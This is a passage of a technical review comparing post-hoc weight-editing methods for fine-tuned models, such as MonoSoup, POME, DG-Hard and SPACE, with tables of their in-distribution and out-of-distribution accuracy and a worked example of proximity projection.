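| No edit | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
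| MonoSoup | 4.17 | 2.08 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 4.7 |
| POME | 4.04 | 4.04 | 4.04 | 0 | 7 |
| DG-Hard | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

### MonoSoup

Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) developed MonoSoup in *Model soups need only one ingredient* to get the benefit of a model soup from a single fine-tuned model. They first used Model Stock to merge every possible pair of 70 CLIP checkpoints. Many merges were worse than the better parent on both ID and OOD accuracy, and the pairs that improved on both tended to have well-aligned updates. They took this as a hint that a single update might also contain parts worth strengthening and parts worth weakening.

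The method cuts the singular values of each layer's update after the k-th, which gives ΔW = ΔW_strong + ΔW_weak. In one version, k comes from an energy threshold like SPACE's, applied here to ΔW and usually set at 80%. The automatic version sets k to the effective rank, rounded to a whole number:

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σσ_j.

The effective rank is 1 if a single direction carries the whole update and m if m directions carry equal amounts.

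Two signals then set the weights of the parts. The decay ratio d = (σ_{k+1}/σ_1)² is close to 0 when the singular values fall steeply and close to 1 when they are nearly equal. The other signal, s = ‖ΔW_weak‖ / ‖ΔW‖, is the square root of the share of energy in the weak directions. (Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write it as cos α and call it alignment, but it compares the weak part with the whole update, not with W0.) The edited layer is

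W0 + λ_strong ΔW_strong + λ_weak ΔW_weak,

where

λ_weak = d + (1 − d)s and λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak.

The rule for λ_weak is the only formula that is linear in each signal separately and meets four requirements: λ_weak should be 0 when both signals are 0, 1 when either signal is 1, d when s is 0, and s when d is 0.

In the example, the 80% threshold gives k = 2. The weak part has norm 2, so s = 2/7, and d = (1/6)² = 1/36. This gives λ_weak = 0.31 and λ_strong = 0.69. The update's effective rank is 4.4, so the automatic version would count more directions as strong.

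The two weights always add up to 1, so neither can exceed 1 and MonoSoup never lengthens an update. When both equal 0.5, MonoSoup is the same as WiSE-FT at α = 0.5. Some of its benefit may therefore come simply from moving back towards the pre-trained weights, which makes WiSE-FT the most informative comparison.

### MonoSoup against WiSE-FT and model soups

The main tests use the 70 CLIP ViT-B/32 checkpoints from the original model soups work, all fine-tuned on ImageNet from a linear probe. These are the results for the four most extreme checkpoints, with ImageNet accuracy first and the average over the five OOD sets second:

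| Checkpoint | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, best α | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ID | 80.38 / 47.96 | 78.73 / 49.12 | 80.34 / 48.94 | 80.03 / 49.95 |
| Highest OOD | 78.11 / 50.67 | 78.12 / 51.54 | 78.21 / 50.91 | 78.29 / 51.60 |
| Lowest ID | 74.99 / 38.64 | 78.00 / 45.75 | 77.38 / 45.22 | 77.76 / 46.54 |
| Lowest OOD | 76.53 / 36.71 | 77.11 / 45.20 | 78.03 / 42.78 | 78.55 / 44.21 |

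MonoSoup raised OOD accuracy for all 70 checkpoints, with little or no loss of ImageNet accuracy. The gains are largest for the checkpoints that fine-tuning damaged most. However, WiSE-FT has higher OOD accuracy than the automatic version in all four rows, and lower ImageNet accuracy in three. WiSE-FT had an advantage in this comparison, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose its α by OOD test accuracy, while automatic MonoSoup needs no data. The version with the 80% threshold beats WiSE-FT on both measures for the two strongest checkpoints, but the threshold has to be chosen, and the best value varies between models. About 70% to 85% suited the larger ViT-L/14, while OOD accuracy peaked at 40% to 60% for two other ViT-B/32 models.

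A uniform soup of all 70 checkpoints scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.4% OOD, and a greedy soup scored 81.0% and 50.7%. MonoSoup passes the greedy soup's OOD accuracy only when it starts from the checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy, which a user could not identify without OOD test data. A user would normally pick the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy, and from there both versions of MonoSoup fall short of the greedy soup on both measures. MonoSoup still achieves most of the gain with a tiny fraction of the compute. It edits a ViT-B/32 in about three seconds and a 14-billion-parameter language model in under 90 seconds.

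The results are better for models that began from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. One such checkpoint scored 78.1% on ImageNet and 46.7% OOD after plain fine-tuning. WiSE-FT raised this to 78.8% and 52.5%, and MonoSoup to 78.9% and 53.1%. Both have higher OOD accuracy than Model Stock, but their ImageNet accuracy is about a point lower. MonoSoup's advantage over WiSE-FT is small, but a second checkpoint gave nearly the same figures. Averaged over the 70 checkpoints, applying WiSE-FT to a model edited by MonoSoup gave a better trade-off than WiSE-FT alone.

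MonoSoup's gains on language models are modest. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B three times on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and MonoSoup raised its scores on three sets of school mathematics problems by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The paper's text reports a gain of 9.2 points, but that is relative to the base model, so most of it comes from fine-tuning.

A test on other languages is closer to a true distribution shift. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics in English lowered its average score over eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. English improved the most, from 40.4% to 47.6%, so MonoSoup did not specifically restore the languages missing from training.

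### POME

MonoSoup keeps the order of the singular values, whereas POME deliberately removes it. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *POME*, took the idea from Muon, an optimizer that gives all the singular values of each training step roughly the same size, so that a few directions do not dominate. Muon does this thousands of times during training. POME does it once, to the finished update, in three steps:

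1. Compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW.
2. Truncate it by keeping the stronger half of the directions and deleting the rest.
3. Level the remaining singular values by setting them all to one common value.

The edited matrix is W0 + cU_kV_kᵀ, where the columns of U_k and V_k are the first k left and right singular vectors of ΔW, and c is the common value. In the example, levelling lowers the largest singular value from 6 to 4.04 and raises the third from 1 to 4.04. POME therefore amplifies some fairly weak directions and removes only the even weaker ones, which it treats as noise.

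Liu and colleagues choose the size of c using a small validation set. They tried updates one to three times as long as the original, and lengths of 1.5 to 2 times worked best for LLaMA3-8B. So POME can move a model further from its pre-trained weights than fine-tuning did, which is the opposite of what WiSE-FT and MonoSoup do.

Liu and colleagues edit only one type of matrix by default, the one that expands the input of each feed-forward block, because editing the attention matrices helped less. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning on MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics problems:

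| Model | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, POME | MATH, fine-tuned | MATH, POME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 67.2 | 69.7 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.3 | 81.4 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.2 | 83.3 | 36.1 | 37.3 |

Two more random seeds gave similar results, and POME improved the score in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Average gains were 1.0 to 1.7 points on programming tests and about 1 point on commonsense questions. POME also helped some models trained by reinforcement learning, although one of the larger gains, from 43.3% to 46.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, represents only one more problem solved out of 30.

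The results give only weak support for calling the deleted half noise. Levelling without truncation raised LLaMA2-7B's average over the two mathematics tests by 1.0 points and LLaMA3-8B's by 0.7, and truncation added a further 0.4 and 0.5. For Gemma2-9B, keeping all the directions worked about as well as keeping half (averages of 60.4% and 60.3%). So the weaker half was mostly unnecessary for the trained skill, but it did little harm. All the tests measure skills the models were trained on, so they don't show whether the deleted directions matter for OOD data.

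### DG-Hard

DG-Hard removes much more of the update and is meant to recover lost abilities. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, model an update as a small number of strong, useful directions plus random noise. They attribute the noise to the small random batch of examples used in each training step, whose accidental effects accumulate in the weights because nothing in the training objective removes them. Rounding could also contribute, since they trained in bfloat16.

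Random-matrix theory describes what pure noise looks like. If an n × n matrix has independent random entries with standard deviation ν, its largest singular value is close to 2ν√n when n is large. Anything clearly above that edge must come from something other than the noise. Gavish and Donoho worked out in 2014 where to cut in order to recover a low-rank matrix hidden in noise with the smallest expected squared error. For square matrices, the cut is at

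(4/√3)ν√n ≈ 2.31ν√n.

The median singular value gives an estimate of the unknown noise level ν, because nearly all the directions are assumed to be noise. For a square matrix of pure noise, the median is about 0.81ν√n, so the cut is 2.86 times the median. The constant is different for matrices that are not square. DG-Hard keeps every singular value above the cut unchanged and sets the others to zero. In the example, the median is 1 and the cut is 2.86, so only 6 and 3 are kept.

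In one feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, only 30 of 3,072 directions survived the cut, and the spectrum of the rest closely matched the prediction for noise. The model may still use the discarded directions, because the match concerns only the shape of the spectrum. The cut is also optimal for reconstructing a matrix, but it may not be optimal for accuracy.

DG-Hard deletes all of a large square matrix of pure noise, whereas automatic MonoSoup would keep most of it. The effective rank of such a matrix is about 80% of its full rank, so MonoSoup classifies most of the noise as strong. Its formula then keeps about 90% of the strong part and 10% of the weak part.

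### What DG-Hard recovers

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven question-answering tasks each, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than three. Returning to the pre-trained model would repair every loss but erase every gain, so they measured how well the losses were repaired and how well the gains were kept as two separate results.

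On average, DG-Hard recovered 81% of the lost accuracy and kept 73% of the incidental gains. WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 recovered 76% and kept 56%. Both retained about 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the target task. In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard restored it to 81.6% and WiSE-FT to 85.9%, and neither lowered the medical score.

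DG-Hard's advantage depends on the model. On a score that balances average performance on other benchmarks against performance on the target task, DG-Hard won six of the seven Qwen comparisons and tied the other. On Llama, WiSE-FT won four, DG-Hard won one, and two were ties. Each fine-tuned model comes from a single training run.

Some of the gains on Qwen may also come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, rather than from new abilities. This would likely explain why its accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, rose from 50.6% to between 85% and 89% after each of the seven fine-tuning tasks, including medical questions. If so, part of DG-Hard's lead in preserving gains comes from keeping one fairly simple change in behaviour, stored in a few strong directions.

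Abro and Tahir also tested refusals of harmful requests for three of the tasks, and DG-Hard restored some of them. Fine-tuning Llama on Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns, lowered its refusal rate from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0%. DG-Hard reversed only about half of the increase in how harmful the answers were, which was measured on a separate scale. Fine-tuning Qwen on medical questions raised its refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and DG-Hard lowered it to 91.5%, below the original rate.

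### Pruning single weights and scaling whole layers

Other methods select individual entries of the update instead of directions. TIES (2023) keeps only the largest entries, often the top 20%. When it merges several models, it also chooses a majority sign for each weight and averages the entries with that sign, but this step has no effect on a single update. DARE (2024) drops entries at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected update stays the same. Forgetting-aware pruning, or FAPM (2025), scores entries higher if they changed a lot in absolute terms, but lower if they changed a lot relative to the pre-trained weight. It then resets the lowest-scoring 90% to their pre-trained values.

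In Abro and Tahir's main tests, FAPM recovered 87% of the lost accuracy but kept none of the incidental gains, and retained only 78% of the accuracy on the target task. They compared TIES and DARE with the other methods in a smaller experiment that held the size of the update roughly fixed. It used a variant of DARE that does not enlarge the surviving entries. These are the accuracies for Qwen fine-tuned on Winogrande:

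| Model | Share of update norm kept (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Winogrande (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 100 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 50 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| TIES | 50 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| DARE, no rescaling | 35 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 47.3 | 79.7 |
| DG-Hard, adjusted | 50 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

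TIES restored the old abilities but lost most of what the model had learned about Winogrande. DG-Hard kept almost all of it with an update of the same size. In this case at least, selecting singular directions separated the useful change from the rest far better than selecting individual entries by size. At their usual settings, TIES and DARE hardly shrink the update, and they left GSM8K accuracy at 57.3% and 56.3%, about the same as after fine-tuning.

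Two further methods work by layer. LiNeS (2025) multiplies the update by a factor that grows linearly with depth, so the early layers, which tend to hold more general features, stay closest to their pre-trained values. It raised the CLIP checkpoint's ID accuracy from 78.1% to 78.7% and its OOD accuracy from 46.7% to 52.2%, close to WiSE-FT, but it requires labelled data to choose its settings. To improve OOD accuracy after several models are merged, *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) scores how redundant the parameters in each task vector are, layer by layer, and resets the redundant ones to their pre-trained values before merging.

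### Signal or noise in the weak directions?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that the weak directions hold information a model needs under distribution shift. Abro and Tahir treat nearly all of them as noise, and Liu and colleagues treat the weaker half as noise. Different cutoffs alone don't explain this disagreement. For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, deleting weak directions lowered both ID and OOD accuracy even when the remaining directions held 95% of the energy. DG-Hard kept only about 10% of the energy in the Qwen update for Winogrande and about 3% in the Llama update for medical questions, yet accuracy on both target tasks changed by at most half a point.

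The breadth of the task explains much of the difference. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated their truncation on CLIP models fine-tuned for 20 smaller tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or car models. On these tasks, 5% of the directions gave nearly the full accuracy. ImageNet is far more varied and seems to require many small changes to learn. Most of Abro and Tahir's tasks involve answering yes or no or choosing from a few options, so they more closely resemble the 20 small tasks. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their filter could fail when the useful signal is spread over many weak directions.

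The type of model could also matter, but we can't separate its effect from the task's, because the truncation experiments behind MonoSoup used only image models and none of the language models learned a task as broad as ImageNet. When Bao and colleagues applied all three methods to the same two language models, each method raised both the ID and the OOD average above plain fine-tuning, so the opposing assumptions about the weak directions did not lead to opposite results on those models.

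The papers also disagree partly because they measure different things. POME's tests contain no OOD data, so its results don't rule out weak directions that matter only under a distribution shift. The ImageNet experiment doesn't establish that such directions exist, because truncation lowered ID accuracy as well, and the fall in OOD accuracy may not reflect a loss of effective robustness.

A more basic disagreement is over where the damage lies. Abro and Tahir place it in the weak directions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues place it mainly in the strong ones, because keeping only the strong part of a CLIP model's update moved its internal representations almost as far from the pre-trained model's as full fine-tuning did. A model with only the weak part stayed closest to the pre-trained model and had better OOD accuracy but worse ID accuracy. However, the weak part is also a much smaller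 change to the weights, and WiSE-FT gets a similar effect by scaling down any update with a small α. A fair comparison would scale both parts to the same norm.

The fixed-size experiment on Qwen comes closest to such a comparison, and it does not support the claim that the damage is in the weak directions. WiSE-FT keeps every weak direction at half strength, yet it recovered slightly more of the lost GSM8K accuracy than DG-Hard, and clearly more on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. DG-Hard did better on the abilities that fine-tuning had improved. In that experiment, the singular values of ΔW indicated where the gains were stored, but deleting the weak directions repaired no more damage than shrinking the whole update.

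## Does removing the aligned part keep out-of-distribution accuracy without costing the task?

SPACE deletes the part of an update that acts on the input directions W0 amplifies most, on the theory that those directions carry the model's earlier abilities. If the theory is right, the edit should restore OOD accuracy and keep most of what the model learned about the new task. Bao and colleagues tested this on language models. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 solved math problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection, and Qwen3-14B-Base on Math-CoT-20k, which has about 20,000 problems with much longer solutions. They trained each model for one pass through its data, then applied SPACE and eight other post-hoc methods to each.

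Three of the six ID benchmarks are broad sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), and the other three come from school competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023). The six OOD benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (science), LiveCodeBench (programming), IFEval (instructions), AlpacaEval (chat) and HaluEval (hallucinations). The table gives the change in each average, in points, relative to the plain fine-tuned model:

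| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, ID | Qwen2.5-7B, OOD | Qwen3-14B-Base, ID | Qwen3-14B-Base, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | +0.78 | +2.17 | −1.14 | −0.10 |
| TIES | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.36 | +1.26 |
| LiNeS | −0.45 | +1.96 | +1.70 | −0.15 |
| DARE | −0.67 | −0.30 | +1.15 | +0.63 |
| POME | +1.01 | +0.65 | +1.45 | +0.63 |
| FAPM | +1.84 | +1.02 | −1.46 | −0.89 |
| DG-Hard | +1.37 | +0.02 | +0.74 | +0.46 |
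| MonoSoup | +0.61 | +1.56 | +1.37 | +0.98 |
| SPACE | +2.85 | +2.26 | +2.41 | +1.52 |

SPACE has the largest gain in every column. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the ID average from 15.5 to 18.4 and the OOD average from 29.5 to 31.7, above the pre-trained model's 30.7. On Qwen3-14B-Base, it raised the ID average from 56.7 to 59.1 and the OOD average from 46.4 to 47.9. On average, then, removing the aligned part improved task performance.

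SPACE does well in all four columns, while most of the other methods do well in one or two and poorly in another. The OOD results alone would not be a strong reason to prefer it. On Qwen2.5-7B, WiSE-FT improved OOD accuracy almost as much by shrinking the whole update, and SPACE's advantage is clearer in mathematics. On Qwen3-14B-Base, however, WiSE-FT lowered both averages.

### How reliable are the differences?

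SPACE leads the runner-up by 1.01 and 0.09 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.71 and 0.26 points on Qwen3-14B-Base. Bao and colleagues reduced the noise in the scores by sampling several answers to each question on most benchmarks. But they report no error bars or repeated training runs with different random seeds, so the noise from training is unknown.

DARE gives a rough idea of how much the averages can move by chance, because its edit is random and leaves the expected update unchanged. It changed the ID average by −0.67 points on one model and +1.15 on the other. If those changes are mostly noise, a difference of less than about a point between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Some benchmarks are also very hard for the smaller model. On AIME 2025, SPACE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.83% to 1.46%, or from four correct answers to seven in 480 attempts.

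The consistency of the results is more convincing than the size of any one gain. SPACE raised both averages in all 20 combinations of model, data and training settings that Bao and colleagues report. Fourteen of the 20 use Qwen2.5-7B, so the tests are not independent, but chance would rarely produce such a uniform pattern. SPACE also had a larger gain than MonoSoup, the only rival that appears in most of the later tests, on 25 of 26 averages.

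Tuning favoured SPACE slightly. Bao and colleagues ran most competing methods at the settings recommended in the original papers. For FAPM, whose default did badly, they tried several settings and kept 90% of the update's entries instead of the usual 10%. They judged SPACE's 50% energy threshold by its results on Qwen2.5-7B on the same 12 benchmarks as in the table. They kept that threshold for the other models, which are therefore cleaner tests. WiSE-FT appears at a single setting, although its best α varies between models, and a larger α might have avoided its loss on Qwen3-14B-Base.

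The code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. Bao and colleagues tested SPACE only on language tasks, not on CLIP or any other image model, so its effect on natural shifts such as ImageNet-Sketch is unknown.

### Modest repairs to large losses

An average gain of two points can conceal how much of the damage remains. Bao and colleagues trained five more models on Math-CoT-20k, two of which (Olmo and Llama) had already learned to follow instructions. IFEval had some of the heaviest losses. The last column gives the share of the IFEval loss that SPACE recovered:

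| Model | ID gain | OOD gain | IFEval before training | IFEval after training | IFEval after SPACE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | +0.58 | +2.37 | 57.67 | 45.32 | 53.84 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.73 | +1.69 | 46.76 | 30.46 | 32.61 | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.88 | +1.77 | 54.08 | 35.85 | 40.89 | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | +2.41 | +1.52 | 65.35 | 48.80 | 54.08 | 32% |
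| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | +0.97 | +0.99 | 83.57 | 79.26 | 82.49 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.38 | +3.66 | 81.89 | 29.14 | 36.81 | 15% |

Llama has the largest OOD gain in the table, but it is also the clearest failure. SPACE restored only about 29% of what Llama had lost across the six OOD benchmarks. Training cut its IFEval score from 81.89 to 29.14, and SPACE raised it only to 36.81, which is still too low for uses that depend on following instructions. Its programming score fell from 18.92 to 8.41 with training and recovered to 12.20 with SPACE.

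These tests don't include WiSE-FT, which would be most informative on Llama. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, halving the update recovered 76% of the lost accuracy on average. Their tasks were easier to learn, so the figure may not carry over, but plain averaging could well have recovered more of the accuracy Llama lost than SPACE did, perhaps with lower accuracy in mathematics.

The OOD average also barely reflects changes in chat quality. AlpacaEval's score is the average rating from a reward model, a network trained to grade answers. In these experiments the ratings run from about −3 to 1, so they hardly affect the average. Llama's rating fell from 1.17 to −1.87, most of that range, but this lowered its six-part average by only half a point. On Qwen3-14B-Base, WiSE-FT restored chat quality better than SPACE did, with a rating of −0.18 against −0.36, though the difference is barely visible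 in the main results. The fine-tuned model's rating was −0.92 and the pre-trained model's was 0.42. Leaving AlpacaEval out would not change the ranking on Qwen2.5-7B, where the OOD gains would become 2.70 points for SPACE and 2.61 for WiSE-FT.

### Coding and medicine

Bao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 programming examples and, separately, on about 23,500 medical ones. These are the changes in the averages relative to plain fine-tuning:

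| Method | Coding, ID | Coding, OOD | Medicine, ID | Medicine, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | −1.02 | −0.58 | −1.02 | +0.39 |
| MonoSoup | +0.01 | +0.62 | +1.00 | +1.09 |
| SPACE | +0.36 | +1.29 | +3.17 | +0.90 |

Both experiments are weak tests of whether SPACE preserves new learning, because the models learned little. Training on code raised the average score on the five coding benchmarks by only 0.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, the score fell from 28.96 to 23.09, and SPACE lowered it further to 22.77.

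Medical training left the ID average unchanged at about 57%, and SPACE raised it by 3.17 points, largely by reversing a loss within the target domain. On the medical part of GPQA, training had lowered accuracy from 44.87% to 36.92%, and SPACE raised it to 47.69%. Without that benchmark, the average gain would be 1.27 points. On MedQA, which improved most with training (from 58.68% to 65.12%), SPACE lowered accuracy by half a point. MonoSoup's OOD gain was only 0.19 points larger than SPACE's.

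### The effect of training settings

For Qwen2.5-7B on NuminaMath-CoT, Bao and colleagues varied the length of training. The averages before and after SPACE are:

| Epochs | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | SPACE, ID | SPACE, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 18.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 33.6 | 20.6 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 35.2 | 22.0 | 35.8 |
| 8 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 24.1 | 35.2 |

A second epoch of ordinary training raises both averages more than applying SPACE after one epoch does. From two epochs on, the plain fine-tuned model's OOD average is higher than the pre-trained model's 30.7, so there is no average loss for SPACE to repair. SPACE adds least after four epochs, when the plain model's OOD average peaks, and much more after eight, when that average has fallen by almost three points.

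The learning rate shows a similar pattern. Bao and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the main experiments. Lowering it to 2 × 10⁻⁵, without any editing, left the ID average at 15.5 and raised the OOD average from 29.5 to 31.0, which is two-thirds of SPACE's OOD gain in the main experiments. At this lower rate, SPACE added 1.73 points to the OOD average but only 0.05 to the ID average. Raising the rate to 10⁻⁴ cut the ID average to 12.8, and SPACE then added 4.92 points ID and 3.03 OOD. SPACE helps most when training has gone badly, which makes it useful to someone who has received a finished model and cannot retrain it. The headline gains therefore depend on a comparison with a poorly trained model.

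Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, give a reason to expect this. They created Math-CoT-20k and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on it with the same learning rate and batch size as Bao and colleagues, but for eight epochs instead of one. Many OOD scores fell early in training and later recovered. IFEval ended at 68.9%, above its starting value of 64.2%, whereas SPACE brought the one-epoch model only to 54.08%. The two groups used different limits on answer length, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 15 points. Longer training does not always work. InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score was still four points below its starting value after eight epochs.

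Answer length may also contribute to the early dip. Ren and colleagues found that answers were longest when accuracy was lowest, as the models kept exploring unproductive lines of reasoning. Bao and colleagues cut off Qwen3-14B-Base at 16,384 tokens, half of Ren and colleagues' limit. An edit that shortened the answers could therefore raise scores because more of them finished within the limit. This is a conjecture that accuracy figures alone cannot confirm.

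The choice of data mattered even more. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on NuminaMath solutions for eight epochs, its MATH-500 score fell from 77.8% to 74.8% and its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on Math-CoT-20k instead raised the two scores to 95.1% and 55.1%. SPACE's largest gains in mathematics thus come from a model trained on data that can lower scores even in that subject.

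SPACE also improves accuracy when combined with other training methods. DFT is a variant of supervised fine-tuning that gives the tokens of a solution different weights, and ASFT also keeps the model's predictions close to a reference. On their own, DFT and ASFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's ID average to 21.7 and 26.0 respectively, above the 18.4 that SPACE reached after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying SPACE after DFT added 1.67 points ID and 0.90 OOD, and applying it after ASFT added 0.32 ID and 1.07 OOD. After training with LoRA, which restricts the update to a low rank, SPACE added 0.53 points ID and 3.44 OOD.

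SPACE can also save computation. After 100 of the roughly 390 steps in an epoch, plain fine-tuning trailed its final result by 1.09 points in-distribution and 0.70 points out-of-distribution. Applying SPACE at that point put the model ahead of that final result by 1.28 and 2.10 points, respectively.

### Which parts of the edit matter?

Bao and colleagues varied one feature of SPACE at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. Shrinking the protected subspace weakened the gains. Enlarging it raised OOD accuracy further but reduced the gain in mathematics, so the threshold involves a trade-off between old abilities and the new task, although the default setting improves both. Removing only a fraction of the aligned component generally helped less than removing all of it.

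Most of the benefit came from editing the feed-forward matrices. Editing the attention matrices had little effect alone, but it helped somewhat once the feed-forward matrices had been edited. Within the feed-forward blocks, editing the expanding "up" matrix, which POME does by default, helped most. Editing the "down" matrix, which restores the original size, had no useful effect alone. Bao and colleagues point to earlier work that places factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, but this doesn't explain why two matrices in the same block behave so differently. Editing every two-dimensional matrix, including the word embeddings and the output layer, worked best.

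Removing changes along W0's leading input directions worked clearly better than removing them along its leading output directions. Subspaces taken from ΔW also did worse than those taken from W0, which supports using the pre-trained weights as the reference, at least for this kind of edit.

### The bottom subspace

Bao and colleagues removed the part of the update that acts on W0's weakest input directions and kept the part that acts on the strongest. This strongly restored OOD accuracy, though it added almost nothing in mathematics. The result fits the theory badly, because if the strongest directions hold the model's earlier abilities, keeping that part of the update should have left the damage in place.

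The amount removed may be part of the explanation. Bao and colleagues set the size of the bottom subspace with the same 50% threshold, which could mean two things. They may have counted upwards from the smallest singular value until they had included half of the energy. Each weak direction holds little energy, so this takes at least half of all directions. With singular values of 4, 3, 3 and 2, for example, the top subspace needs two directions and the bottom one needs three. The edit would then delete much of the update and act like WiSE-FT with a small α. Alternatively, they may have taken as many weak directions as there are directions in the top subspace, in which case size would explain less.

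Under either procedure, OOD accuracy can recover without any reversal in the principal directions. WiSE-FT's OOD gain of 2.17 points on the same model suggests the same. The principal subspace stands out in these experiments for the improvement in mathematics, which the theory about earlier abilities does not predict. That improvement fits better with Yang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, in which removing the overlap with the leading directions raised accuracy on the trained task. Changes along the strongest directions may make a network worse at everything, including the new task.

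The theory could still hold in a weaker form. SPACE projects only on the input side, so a change that acts on a weak input direction can still alter the layer's strongest outputs. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in an image classifier. They adapted a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet to Caltech101, another set of object photographs, training 32 neighbouring singular components of each matrix at a time. The model forgot ImageNet the most when they trained the strongest 32 or the weakest 32, and the least when they trained components in between. Training the weakest components also disturbed the strongest ones, which were meant to stay fixed. When they deleted single components from the pre-trained model, removing the strongest ones reduced ImageNet accuracy the most. The principal directions can therefore be important for old abilities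 even though harmful updates also begin in other directions.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) blocked that route in *Towards Continual Learning*, using a different method from SPACE. During training, they confined each update to the weakest 1% of directions on both the input and the output side. With the strictest form of the method, Qwen3-8B lost only about one point on its earlier abilities on average. Changes among the weakest directions therefore seem to do little harm when they cannot reach the strong ones. But the method protects the other 99% of directions, far more than would usually be called principal, so we cannot tell from this result which of them matter.

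*Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* describes roughly the reverse of SPACE for models trained with reinforcement learning. After training, the method keeps the part of the update that lies in the pre-trained model's spectral space and deletes the part orthogonal to it. The paper reports that the gains in reasoning survive. Both methods could be right for their own kind of training, but then alignment with W0 would not be enough to show that a change is harmful.

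A random control would help separate these explanations. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) includes one in an experiment that taught new facts to a small language model, OLMo 2 1B. Deleting the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, which held about 15% of the update's squared norm, kept accuracy on old facts close to the original level. Deleting a random rank-one matrix of the same norm made no difference. The deleted direction comes from ΔW rather than W0, so the experiment does not test SPACE's choice of subspace. An equivalent test for SPACE would delete the update's action on randomly chosen input directions, matching the norm of what SPACE removes. Bao and colleagues' ablations do not include this test, so their OOD gains could come partly from making the update smaller.

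## Is it better to project during training than afterwards?

WiSE-FT, SPACE and MonoSoup all edit a finished model. Other methods restrain the weights while fine-tuning is still under way, so later training steps can respond to the restraint. One of the simplest is L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018. It adds the squared distance from the pre-trained weights to the training loss:

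loss(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖².

The gradient of the added term is λ(θ − θ0), so every step pulls each weight back toward its value in θ0 in proportion to how far it has moved. Ordinary weight decay does the same, but toward zero.

Proximity projection replaces this constant pull with a limit. The weights move freely inside a ball of radius γ around θ0. If a training step ends at a point θ̃ outside the ball, the method moves the weights to the nearest point on its surface:

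θ0 + [γ / max(γ, ‖θ̃ − θ0‖)](θ̃ − θ0).

Suppose θ0 = (1, 1), γ = 2, and a step ends at (4, 5). The displacement from θ0 is (3, 4), which has length 5. Multiplying it by 2/5 gives (1.2, 1.6), so the projected weights are (2.2, 2.6). If the step had ended less than 2 away from θ0, projection would have left the weights unchanged.

This operation shortens the displacement without changing its direction, as WiSE-FT does with α = 0.4. SPACE's subspace projection instead restricts which directions the weights can move in, without capping how far they move. If the first weight were the protected direction, SPACE would change (3, 4) to (0, 4), which is still twice as long as the ball allows.

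Projecting onto the ball during training also differs from applying WiSE-FT once at the end. After each projection, the next gradient is computed at the projected weights, so training can finish away from the straight line between θ0 and the weights that unrestricted fine-tuning would have reached.

### A radius for each layer

An early projection method, MARS-SP (2021), used one radius for all layers. Some layers need to change more than others, but tuning dozens of radii by hand is impractical. TPGM, the trainable projected gradient method (2023), learns a radius for each layer:

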